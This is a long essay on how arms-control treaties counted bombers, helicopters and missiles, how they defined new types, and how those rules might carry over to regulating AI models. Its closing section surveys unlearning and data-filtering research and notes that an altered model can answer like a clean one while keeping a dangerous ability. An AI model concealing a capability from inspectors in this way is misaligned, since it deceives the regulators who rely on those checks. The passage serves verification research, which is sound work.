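Negotiators counted things too big to hide, such as missile silos, submarines and bombers, and agreed on how many warheads each would count as. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, relied heavily on this method. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a copy of the official US commentary, a "warhead" in the treaty's limits is "not a physical object, but a unit of account". If one side removed the missile from a silo, the silo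 still counted as holding a missile, so neither side could lower its count by claiming that its silos were empty.

Under this approach, the treaty's total can differ widely from the number of real weapons. The rule also makes some forces easier to keep under the treaty than others, so the sides bargained hard over the numbers.

### SALT II and the type rule

SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited each side to a combined 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Each heavy bomber counted as one toward the limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) defines heavy bombers partly by naming the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. It also includes future types that could do the same job at least as well, and any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles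 with a range above 600 km.

The treaty then applied a *type rule*: if any item of a type has shown a capability, every item of that type is treated as having it. Every B-52 therefore counted as a heavy bomber, including those in storage. The owner could take an aircraft out of the count only by giving it "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features indicating that it can't do a heavy bomber's job. A change had to affect what the aircraft could do and be visible to a satellite, so new paint wouldn't qualify, and neither would removing wiring from inside the aircraft.

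A weaker test separated B-52s with cruise missiles from those without. Any external difference was enough, presumably because both counted as heavy bombers. The US Air Force added curved fairings where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

The distinction mattered because bombers with long-range cruise missiles also counted toward a limit of 1,320, which they shared with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Those missiles had their own limit of 1,200, so a side with 1,200 of them could still have 120 cruise-missile bombers. The treaty also limited the average load to 28 cruise missiles per bomber, and the two sides agreed not to equip existing bomber types for more than 20. A side with equal numbers of old and new bombers could therefore put 36 missiles on each new bomber if the old ones carried 20.

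Conventional cruise missiles posed the same problem as bombers with several roles. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), by a US Air Force colonel, describes how President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried that Soviet bombers with supposedly conventional missiles would escape the limits. The United States couldn't be confident that the missiles weren't nuclear, so Carter dropped his opposition to including conventional ones. SALT II's definition of a cruise missile therefore doesn't distinguish between nuclear and conventional warheads.

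An aircraft could leave a category if it was visibly altered or if the other side agreed to exclude it. The Soviet Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, closely resembled the Tupolev-95, but the treaty declared it a different type in its current configuration without requiring it to pass the test of observable differences. The Soviet Union also had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers, and it promised to give them observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

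Neither country ratified SALT II, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both honoured its terms until 1986.

### The dispute over the Backfire

Even when a treaty counts weapons by type, negotiators still have to decide which types to count. The Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called Backfire, was hard to classify because it could clearly attack ships and targets in Western Europe and might also have been able to reach the United States.

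Early US analysis credited the Backfire bomber's design with a range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, or about 8,800 to 9,600 km. The first version fell short, and the Soviets redesigned it. Croker reports that several more years of study, some of it by aircraft manufacturers, produced a grudging consensus that the Backfire could just about fly a one-way, high-altitude mission over the United States without refuelling and land in a third country. The Central Intelligence Agency's range estimate remained well below the Defense Intelligence Agency's.

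US officials also disagreed about whether capability was the right test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the Backfire to count because it could reach the United States, though the Pentagon's own SALT staff considered it "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber". The State Department and the arms-control agency looked at where the Soviets had deployed it. About half were with naval aviation and half with the long-range air force, in units meant for targets near the Soviet Union.

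A pure capability test would also have caused trouble for the United States. Soviet negotiators defined a strategic weapon as one that could hit the other side's homeland from wherever it was based, and American aircraft in Europe and Asia could reach Soviet territory. If the Backfire had counted because of its marginal ability to reach America, the Soviets would have demanded that those aircraft count too. The State Department thought the United States would lose far more than it gained from such a test.

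American officials looked for a compromise. A declassified options paper at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library lists leaving the Backfire without a numerical limit, giving it a separate limit of 300, and counting it in the main total. In January 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered to exempt the 120 already built and count all later ones. When the Soviets refused, he proposed a limit of 275 until 1982, but that failed too.

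The 1979 US-Soviet treaty on strategic offensive arms did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber toward its limits. Instead, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement on 16 June 1979, which appears in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. In it, the Soviet Union described the aircraft as a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it the ability to strike the United States, including by in-flight refuelling. The Soviet Union also promised not to raise the production rate, which Brezhnev confirmed would not exceed 30 a year. The United States reserved the right to build a comparable aircraft.

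At 30 a year, the Soviets could have built about 195 more Backfires by the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire, which is nearly 9% of the 2,250 launchers and bombers it allowed each side. The promises were also hard to check. The Joint Chiefs believed that every Backfire could already refuel in flight, so the promise was in effect about how the Soviets would use it. The declassified CIA study *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* responded to concern among intelligence analysts that output might have risen above 30 a year. START I didn't settle the matter either, and the Soviets again made a separate political declaration about the aircraft.

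### START I: ten warheads, eight or one

START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and to 6,000 warheads. Bombers therefore needed a warhead number as well as counting as one vehicle each. The numbers in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* depend on what a bomber's owner had equipped it for:

| Heavy bomber | Warheads it counted as |
|---|---|
| American, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, among the first 150 | 10 |
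| Soviet, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, among the first 180 | 8 |
| Either side's cruise-missile bombers beyond those numbers | The most cruise missiles that any bomber of the same type and variant was equipped for |
| With other nuclear weapons, such as bombs | 1 |
| With non-nuclear weapons only, or used for testing or training | 0 |

An American bomber could carry up to 20 of these missiles and a Soviet one up to 16. The United States could thus have up to 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500 uncounted cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440. These totals are nearly equal, which helps explain the odd numbers in the table. The Soviets had complained that a flat rate undercounted American missiles, and the stricter rule for bombers beyond the first 150 was a concession to them.

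Bombers got this discount largely because they take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. They also have to get past air defences, which the treaty didn't limit. The treaty set a separate limit of 4,900 ballistic-missile warheads, so a side couldn't use the space it saved on bombers to put more than that number on fast missiles.

A softer version of the type rule remained. If a side equipped one bomber for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them unless it lacked the equipment and could be distinguished from those that had it. Suppose the United States had 90 bombers of one type, all carrying only bombs, and equipped one of them for cruise missiles. If the others looked the same, the fleet's count would rise from 90 warheads to 900, provided all 90 were among the first 150 bombers counted as equipped.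 This gave the owner a strong reason to make its variants easy to tell apart.

The same incentive applied within the B-52H fleet, because some aircraft were equipped for 12 cruise missiles and others for 20. Any B-52H beyond the first 150 cruise-missile bombers would count as 20 warheads unless the United States declared the two versions separate variants.

Cruise missiles had their own type rule. If either side had first tested a long-range type from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988, every missile of that type counted as nuclear, even one with a conventional warhead. A later type could count as conventional if it was distinguishable from the nuclear ones.

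As in SALT II, the START I negotiators dealt with some awkward aircraft individually. The Soviet Union's 37 Bear Ds, a naval version of the Tupolev-95, stayed outside the treaty after the Soviets promised that the planes were equipped only for maritime work, exhibited them to American officials and accepted restrictions on where to base them.

### New START's single warhead

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and nuclear bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and nuclear bombers. The Congressional Research Service explains that the treaty counted the actual number of warheads on each missile, but counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead.

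New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out that neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, storing them instead. Counting actual loads would have given a total close to zero, and counting maximum loads would have included weapons that weren't on any aircraft. Counting one warhead per bomber at least kept bombers in the total.

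The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead "fake" because it let each side deploy many more warheads than the limit suggested. Sixty bombers with room for 20 weapons each could carry 1,200 but would use only 60 of the 1,550 places under the limit, leaving 1,490 for missile warheads. At START I's rate of ten per bomber, the same fleet would use 600 places and leave 950. New START also had no separate limit on missile warheads, so a side could use the places it saved on bombers for these faster weapons.

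New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* used the bomber-counting rule to question whether the treaty would necessarily reduce deployed warheads. That criticism is fair if the aim was to limit how many weapons each side could deliver in a war. The rule is easier to defend as a way to limit weapons ready for immediate use, because stored bombs aren't ready. A separate limit on missile warheads would have addressed much of the objection without requiring agreement on how many weapons a bomber really carries.

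New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving no treaty in force that counted American or Russian heavy bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no formal reply before the treaty expired.

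### Conversion, and one bomber under three treaties

START I let a country keep flying a bomber after ending its nuclear role, but the treaty handled gains and losses of capability differently. A bomber that gained long-range nuclear cruise missiles moved into the higher category as soon as it left the workshop. A bomber converted to conventional weapons stayed in its old category until the other side had inspected it or the 20 days allowed for the inspection had passed. This asymmetry is sensible because the side that benefits from a lower count has to wait while the other side checks.

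Under New START, a bomber no longer counted toward the treaty's limits once its owner had made it unable to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed its B-1B fleet and some of its B-52Hs from the count this way. Russia later complained that it couldn't confirm that the converted B-52Hs were unable to carry nuclear weapons. Inspectors can remain unconvinced by a conversion that satisfies the owner's engineers, especially if unconverted aircraft of the same type remain in service.

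Here is how a single B-52H equipped for 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles would count under each treaty:

| | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a delivery vehicle | 1 of 2,250, and 1 of the 1,320 in the stricter limit | 1 of 1,600 | 1 of 700 |
| As warheads | No limit on total warheads | 10 of 6,000, or 20 if it's beyond the first 150 | 1 of 1,550 |
| If it visibly carries nuclear bombs instead | 1 of 2,250 only | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |
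| If its owner converts it to conventional weapons | Still 1 of 2,250, unless visible changes indicate that it can't do a heavy bomber's job | No warheads | Doesn't count |

The same bomber could thus count as one warhead, ten or twenty. SALT II limited delivery vehicles, so a bomber's load mattered only for the stricter limit and for the cap on the average number of cruise missiles per bomber. START I approximated the load and applied a discount, and New START counted each nuclear-equipped bomber as one warhead, whatever its load. SALT II and START I gave the United States a reason to limit how many of its bombers carried cruise missiles, but New START didn't.

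### Helicopters, trainers and armoured vehicles

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, covered equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have 2,000 attack helicopters, 6,800 combat aircraft, 20,000 tanks and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, according to the Kyiv Post. Many of these weapons came in versions with different roles, so the negotiators had to decide which versions counted toward the limits.

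They divided combat helicopters into three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Counts as an attack helicopter? | Can it leave the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised attack | Types designed mainly to fire guided weapons | Yes | No, with one exception |
| Multi-purpose attack | Types designed for several jobs and equipped to fire guided weapons | Yes | Yes, after removal of equipment and a chance for inspection |
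| Combat support | Helicopters without guided weapons, though they may have guns or unguided rockets | No | Already outside |

The strictest rule applied to specialised attack helicopters. The protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists puts every model or version of such a type in that category. Removing a helicopter's missiles wouldn't take it out of the count, since the airframe was built to carry them and its owner could easily put them back.

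The exception covered 100 Soviet Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters equipped for reconnaissance, spotting targets, or taking chemical, biological or radiological samples. The official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that any beyond 100 would count as attack helicopters regardless of their equipment. The cap limited how much the Soviets could gain by relabelling attack helicopters, without requiring anyone to judge each aircraft's true purpose.

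The owner of a multi-purpose helicopter had to remove the fittings for guided weapons, along with the aiming and fire-control systems and their wiring, then notify the other states and let them inspect the result. If a country had both attack and support versions of one type, any helicopter of that type with one of those features counted as an attack helicopter. Classification therefore depended on a helicopter's equipment rather than its current mission.

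That could produce surprising totals. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) reported that the number of British attack helicopters had risen by 20% in a year, mainly because Gazelles had increased from 24 to 45. The Gazelle is a light helicopter that the British Army used largely for observation.

The definition of a combat aircraft also included reconnaissance and electronic-warfare versions of armed aircraft, but excluded primary trainers, which student pilots use for basic instruction. This created a problem for advanced trainers, which can carry weapons and are often two-seat versions of fighters. The treaty published by the OSCE includes a protocol for reclassifying "specific models or versions" of combat-capable trainers as unarmed trainers. Owners had to disarm the aircraft by removing weapon mounts and controls,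 and couldn't reclassify models that the protocol didn't list.

For armoured vehicles, the treaty had a category of "look-alikes", which had the same chassis as a troop carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resembled it from outside, but had no gun of 20 mm or more and no room for an infantry squad. An army might use one as a mobile command post. Look-alikes did not count towards the numerical limits, but countries had to report them, and inspectors could look inside. Without this category, a country could have hidden troop carriers among its command vehicles, or other countries would have had to treat every command vehicle as a troop carrier.

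Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in December 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which the NATO members suspended theirs.

### A nuclear fighter that counted once

An F-16 based in Germany counted as one combat aircraft under the CFE Treaty, even if its squadron also trained to drop nuclear bombs. START I and New START did not count it, because their aircraft limits covered only heavy bombers.

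The omission was deliberate. The Soviets had wanted such aircraft included since the first round of SALT and raised the matter again during the START I talks, but the United States rejected the proposal each time. START I did prevent governments from turning airliners into uncounted nuclear bombers. It banned nuclear weapons on any aircraft not originally built as a bomber if it had a range of 8,000 km or more, or wings and body covering more than 310 square metres when seen from above, according to the official commentary on definitions published by the Federation of American Scientists. Fighters were well below both limits.

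Two treaties could have counted the F-16 without objectionable double counting, because a limit on conventional forces in Europe and a limit on nuclear delivery vehicles would each have restricted a different use of it. But Washington and Moscow never agreed that its nuclear role belonged in a strategic treaty.

### The missile regime's range and payload test

Treaty negotiators could settle disputes over a few dozen types of weapon by listing them, but governments that control missile exports need a rule for products they've never seen. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that seven countries set up in 1987, applies its strictest controls (Category I) to rockets and drones that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting them. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is far enough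 to matter in most regional conflicts.

The test depends on what the system could do. Members have to consider the trade-off between payload and range, so a seller can't avoid the test by advertising a heavier payload and a shorter range. Suppose a company sells a missile that carries 800 kg for 250 km. With a 500 kg payload and the same fuel, it might fly 320 km, which would put it in Category I. Range means the maximum distance on a full load of fuel, even if the seller's software stops the missile sooner. Space rockets are covered too, even if the buyer only wants to launch satellites.

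A capability test like this can also cover systems that its drafters weren't much worried about. A large surveillance or attack drone can carry more than 500 kg over far more than 300 km, so it falls into the same category as a ballistic missile. Crewed aircraft are outside the regime, even though a fighter can carry a heavier load just as far. Two otherwise similar aircraft can therefore face stricter or looser controls depending on whether they carry a pilot.

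The United States, which wanted to sell more large drones, tried to get the other members to change the rule for slower ones. They didn't agree, and in July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which members consider case by case. The change covered most large drones then in use but kept fast cruise missiles under the stricter rule. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of advanced military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters.

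Neither decision changed the 300 km and 500 kg figures, because the members amend the regime's rules by consensus, but the United States changed how it applied those rules. Speed is a reasonable way to separate a reusable surveillance drone from a cruise missile, and there's a good case that the original test was too broad. However, another exporter can now make its own exception for weapons it wants to sell, and the regime has no court or inspectorate to stop it.

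## How did treaties decide that a modified weapon was a new type?

Limits on the number of bombers and helicopters don't stop a country from replacing each one with something better. SALT II was also meant to slow improvement, so it let each side test and deploy only one "new type" of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 km.

A limit on new missile types requires a way to distinguish a new missile from an improved old one, because engineers keep changing missiles in service. The rule has to let both sides replace an ageing motor without letting either design a missile from scratch and give it an old name.

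The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) recounts that the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types. The Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each, which left room for the American MX. Ralph Earle, an American negotiator, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

### SALT II's 5% line

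The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists uses the ICBMs flight-tested by 1 May 1979 as the baseline. A missile was a new type if it differed from them in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages, which are the powered sections that burn in turn;
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage;
- the length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%.

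*Throw-weight* is the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles (which carry the warheads), the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. It's a good measure of what a missile can deliver, but nobody can determine it from a photograph.

The 5% limit applied to decreases as well as increases, so a missile more than 5% smaller also counted as a new type. The negotiators made an exception for missiles that flew with fewer warheads or decoys, because otherwise removing a warhead could have created a new type.

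The fixed date stopped small changes from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a country lengthened a 1979 missile by 4% and later by another 4%. Each change would pass if measured against the previous version, but the final missile would be 8.2% longer than the original and so count as a new type.

The one permitted new type had no 1979 baseline, and its design would change during testing. The treaty gave the country developing it up to 25 launches to settle the missile's dimensions and weights, or fewer if deployment began sooner. After that, the 5% tolerance applied to the new missile too.

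On existing types that carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the re-entry vehicle also had to make up at least half the throw-weight. A missile with a lighter one would have capacity to spare, and its owner could quickly add more warheads.

### The dispute over the SS-25

In late 1982, the Soviet Union began testing a missile with several warheads, which the United States called the SS-24, and declared it the one new type the treaty allowed. A few months later, American intelligence detected tests of a smaller missile with one warhead, the SS-25. The Soviet Union said this was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The United States said it was a prohibited second new type.

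The argument was mainly about throw-weight. According to the Washington Post, the US arms-control agency put the new SS-25's throw-weight 50% above the old SS-13's. *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, another press report, states that the administration credited the SS-13 with half the SS-25's throw-weight, which would make the increase 100%. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25.

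Both American figures are far outside the 5% tolerance, but each is a ratio of two estimates, and errors in opposite directions compound. If the estimated ratio was 1.5 and the true ratio was 1.05, the SS-13's real throw-weight could have been about 20% above the American estimate and the estimate for the SS-25 about 20% too high. An estimated ratio of 2 would require both errors to be about 38%, which is much harder to believe.

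The estimate for the baseline missile, the SS-13, was the weaker of the two. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, cites an Arms Control Association report that American intelligence on the SS-13 was less solid than on newer and more important missiles. The Soviets had deployed few SS-13s. SALT II set a tolerance of 5% without recording the SS-13's measurements, and the Soviets wouldn't disclose them. Miller concludes that the evidence was unclear even though the treaty was clear. The percentage was clear, but the treaty helped cause the dispute about the evidence by leaving out the baseline figures.

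The United States estimated the SS-25's characteristics by watching test flights and intercepting *telemetry*, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground. The Soviets encrypted much of this data, and American officials said they did so most heavily on the SS-25. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and let each side judge when it did. More specific wording would have required the Americans to reveal what they could intercept.

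The American finding became firmer over time. Reagan (1984) told Congress that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous" and that the missile was a "probable violation". He added a second argument: if the SS-25 was an existing type, its re-entry vehicle weighed less than half its throw-weight, so it broke the other rule. This countered the Soviet defence, but it relied on the only test for which the Americans had data. By December 1985, after nearly three years of tests, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) called the evidence on throw-weight convincing and said that both the testing and the deployment were violations.

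When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced in October 1985 that the SS-25 was in service, a Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman still denied that any deployment had breached SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that a few Western analysts thought the missile might be similar enough to an existing one to be allowed under the treaty.

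The American case looks stronger, since the estimated increase was at least ten times the tolerance. But the United States couldn't prove its case to anyone who distrusted its intelligence, and it had an interest in the outcome because it was developing a second new missile, the Midgetman.

In May 1986, President Reagan ended American observance of SALT II. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) gives a continuing pattern of Soviet violations, including the SS-25, as the main reason. According to Weinberger, the Soviets had by then deployed 72 of the missiles on trucks, which made them hard to find and destroy.

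### START I changed the test and the incentive

START I also defined a new type, but it used the definition to count warheads rather than to limit new types, as SALT II had. It attributed a number of warheads to each declared type and barred countries from testing that type with more. A country that wanted to put extra warheads on a missile therefore had a reason to call it a new type, the opposite of its incentive under SALT II.

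The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, part of the official American commentary, says the definition was meant to require significant engineering and flight-testing before a missile could count as a new type. This helps explain why most of the tolerances went up. With a wider tolerance, a country has to change a missile more before it counts as new, which helps a country that wants to avoid the label and hinders one that wants it.

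Under the definition in the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, a new type of missile had to differ from every previously declared type in at least one listed respect, but that respect could vary. For example, it could differ from one type in its propellant and from another in its diameter. Moving an old ICBM onto a submarine did not make it a new type.

An invented missile shows how far the two definitions diverge. Suppose a country enlarges an existing missile as follows.

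| Characteristic | Old missile | Modified missile | Change | New under SALT II if the change is | New under START I if the change is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3 | 3 | None | Any | Any |
| Propellant | Solid | Solid | None | Any | Any |
| Launch weight | 45,000 kg | 48,150 kg | +7% | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Full length | 20.0 m | 20.8 m | +4% | More than 5% | Not used |
| Length without the front section | 18.0 m | 18.7 m | +3.9% | Not used | 10% or more |
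| First-stage length | 8.0 m | 8.5 m | +6.3% | Not used | 10% or more |
| Diameter (widest at the first stage) | 1.80 m | 1.85 m | +2.8% | More than 5% | 5% or more |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,150 kg | +15% | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length |

Under SALT II, the modified missile's launch weight and throw-weight each make it a new type. Under START I, it's still the old type. It would also be new under START I if its throw-weight rose by 22%, to 1,220 kg, because its first stage has already grown by more than 5%.

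Washington had called a 50% increase in the SS-25's throw-weight a violation, but under START I an increase of that size alone wouldn't have made a missile a new type. Throw-weight counted only alongside a change in length, which inspectors could measure.

START I supplied many of the definitions and checks that the earlier dispute over the SS-25 had lacked, though the official commentary on its definition of a new type doesn't mention that missile. The treaty defined first-stage length as the length of the solid motor, or the combined length of the liquid-fuel tanks, and required the owner to demonstrate a new type's throw-weight at a specified range. If a country claimed a new type based on launch weight, the other side could weigh both the new missile and the existing one, or use another agreed method. The treaty's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* required the owner to exhibit a new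 missile outside its canister, along with a separate first stage. The treaty also banned the encryption of telemetry, with limited exceptions.

START I listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types, so neither government had to concede the old argument.

### The INF Treaty and the range of a cruise missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty defined a new cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so a short test flight couldn't show that a missile was legal.

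In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft at longer ranges from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018, the American intelligence chief, Dan Coats, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test might have looked permissible alone, but together they indicated a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

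Russia denied this. In January 2019, it displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. It said the 9M729 was an upgrade of an older missile, the 9M728, and had a heavier warhead and a maximum range of 480 km, 4% below the limit. American officials stayed away and said, correctly, that a stationary display couldn't show how far a missile would fly. The other NATO governments backed the American finding.

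Russia made three charges of its own.

| American system | Russia's argument | The American answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mk 41 launchers at missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland | Navy ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the Mk 41, so the land version could too | The land version lacks the necessary software and equipment, and has never launched a cruise missile |
| Target missiles for missile-defence tests | They fly like the banned intermediate-range missiles | The treaty allows existing rocket stages for research and testing |
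| Armed drones | They are uncrewed, fly on wings and deliver weapons, as a ground-launched cruise missile does | They are reusable aircraft that return to base |

Russia's charge that American armed drones violated the INF Treaty had some support in the treaty's wording, because the definition of a cruise missile didn't require it to be a one-way weapon. But neither government was thinking of armed drones when they signed the treaty in 1987, and Russia was developing them too.

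The launcher charge was harder to dismiss. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and later that month fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The Pentagon said the launcher was configured differently from the one in Romania. The test showed that a land-based Mk 41 could be adapted to fire cruise missiles, but not that anyone had adapted the launchers at the missile-defence sites.

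Later evidence suggests that the 9M729 has roughly the range the United States had alleged. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the missile at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is a party to the war, so it is not a neutral source.

### What made a criterion workable

Throw-weight and range, the measures that mattered most militarily, were the hardest to observe. Length and diameter mattered less in themselves, but it's difficult to build a much more powerful missile without changing one of them. Using several measures therefore gave inspectors more chances to notice a redesign. The INF Treaty's limit depended on range alone, so the two sides had no second measurement to consult when they disagreed about range.

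Measuring how much a weapon has changed also requires agreed starting values. SALT II specified which characteristics to measure, but the parties had no agreed values for the SS-13 missile. Under START I, each side declared its missiles' characteristics in advance, and a later claim that a missile was a new type had to refer to those declarations.

Parties can disagree about what even good measurements mean, and each treaty set up a commission to hear such disputes. In the mid-1970s, the Soviets appeared to be building extra missile silos in breach of an earlier agreement. Miller recounts that they gave the Americans information showing that the new structures didn't contain missiles, which settled the matter. The same commission failed to resolve the dispute over the SS-25. Reagan reported that the United States had raised its complaints there for three years, while Miller says Moscow refused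 to discuss compliance with a treaty that Washington wouldn't ratify. The INF Treaty's commission met about the 9M729 in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything, more than 15 years after the treaty's inspections had ended. A commission could resolve a misunderstanding when the accused side was willing to open its records, but it couldn't force that side to open them.

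## Which of these counting rules work for AI models?

Treaty rules about types and declared baselines work fairly well for AI models. Under another rule, a bomber no longer counted once its owner had removed its nuclear role. That rule is a bad fit for AI models because nobody can yet show that a finished model has permanently lost a capability.

### Inheriting the base model's class

Under SALT II's type rule, every B-52 counted as a heavy bomber unless visible differences set it apart. The AI counterpart would put every derivative in its base model's class until someone showed that it belonged elsewhere. In the worked example, all six derivatives would start in the EU's systemic-risk class, including the hospital version. Firm B could classify its version without knowing the original's training compute, and a chain of firms couldn't escape the class by each adding slightly less than a third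 to the training compute.

A regulator can apply the same idea when counting compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre counts a fine-tuned model's compute as the base model's total plus the compute used for fine-tuning and for producing its data. He also includes the teacher's training compute in a distilled model's total. The eight-billion-parameter student would then count as about 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times the EU threshold. The Commission leaves out the teacher's training, so the same student can count as only 7% of the threshold under its method.

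Aguirre's method closes the distillation loophole but covers too many models. A tiny model that sorts emails into folders would also count as more than 10^26 FLOP if it had learned from the big model's labels. An AI version of the rule would need a way to remove models from the count, as SALT II did for visibly altered bombers. A triage model that can only answer "urgent" or "not urgent" would be an obvious candidate for removal, provided nobody can easily restore its ability to write.

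Type rules also worked in the other direction, since one bomber with cruise missiles could move its whole type into a higher category. For AI, this would mean that if one derivative shows a dangerous ability, the base model and its other derivatives count as having it too. That makes sense when the modification took little compute. If the hospital supplier's 6 × 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning produced a model that was good at designing pathogens, anyone with the base weights could do the same, and the regulator should reclassify the base. It makes less sense after Firm A's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because most firms with a copy of the base model couldn't repeat what Firm A did, whereas a country that had equipped one bomber could generally equip the rest.

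### One family, one entry

START I and New START counted many bombers as carrying a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many they actually carried. A regulator could likewise count a base model and all its derivatives as one entry. The Commission's lifecycle rule already does this for versions made by a single developer. If the rule also covered versions made by outside firms, the seven sets of weights and four firms in the worked example would share one entry, without any measurement.

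But a wrong number for an individual bomber was acceptable under the treaties because they limited the total. AI regulators rarely add models up. They need to know which version to test, whose documents to read and which firm to call after an incident, so a single entry for the family isn't enough. The entry would also have to list each version and its maker, much as START I recorded variants within a type.

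A flat count also affects what owners build, as it did under New START. If a developer's whole model family counts once, the developer has a reason to keep extending an old base model instead of starting a new one. The EU's 2027 deadline for older models already encourages this.

### Removing a capability to leave the class

START I lowered a converted bomber's count only after the other side had inspected it or let the time for inspection run out. If a firm says it has removed virology knowledge from its model and asks for a lower biological-weapons rating, an inspector would need to confirm that the knowledge was gone and could not easily be restored.

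The usual technique is *unlearning*, which alters a model after training. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most approaches fine-tune the model on the data it's meant to forget. *Position* (2026) would reserve the term "unlearning" for methods whose result is equivalent to retraining the model without that data. By that definition, the model must also lose any useful skill the data taught it. A method that keeps the skill only suppresses or edits the model's knowledge, though it may still be worth using.

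Current unlearning methods do poorly by the stricter standard. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse their effects, even when a model was trained to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. An altered model can therefore learn to answer like a clean one and still have the ability, so an inspector who only asks it questions may wrongly conclude that the ability is gone.

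Filtering the training data works better because the model never learns most of the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

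*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the effect of filtering out individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Rathi and Radford conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

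In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had filtered out. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters.

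| Treatment | Fine-tuning needed to undo it (tokens) | Share of pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out medical documents | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
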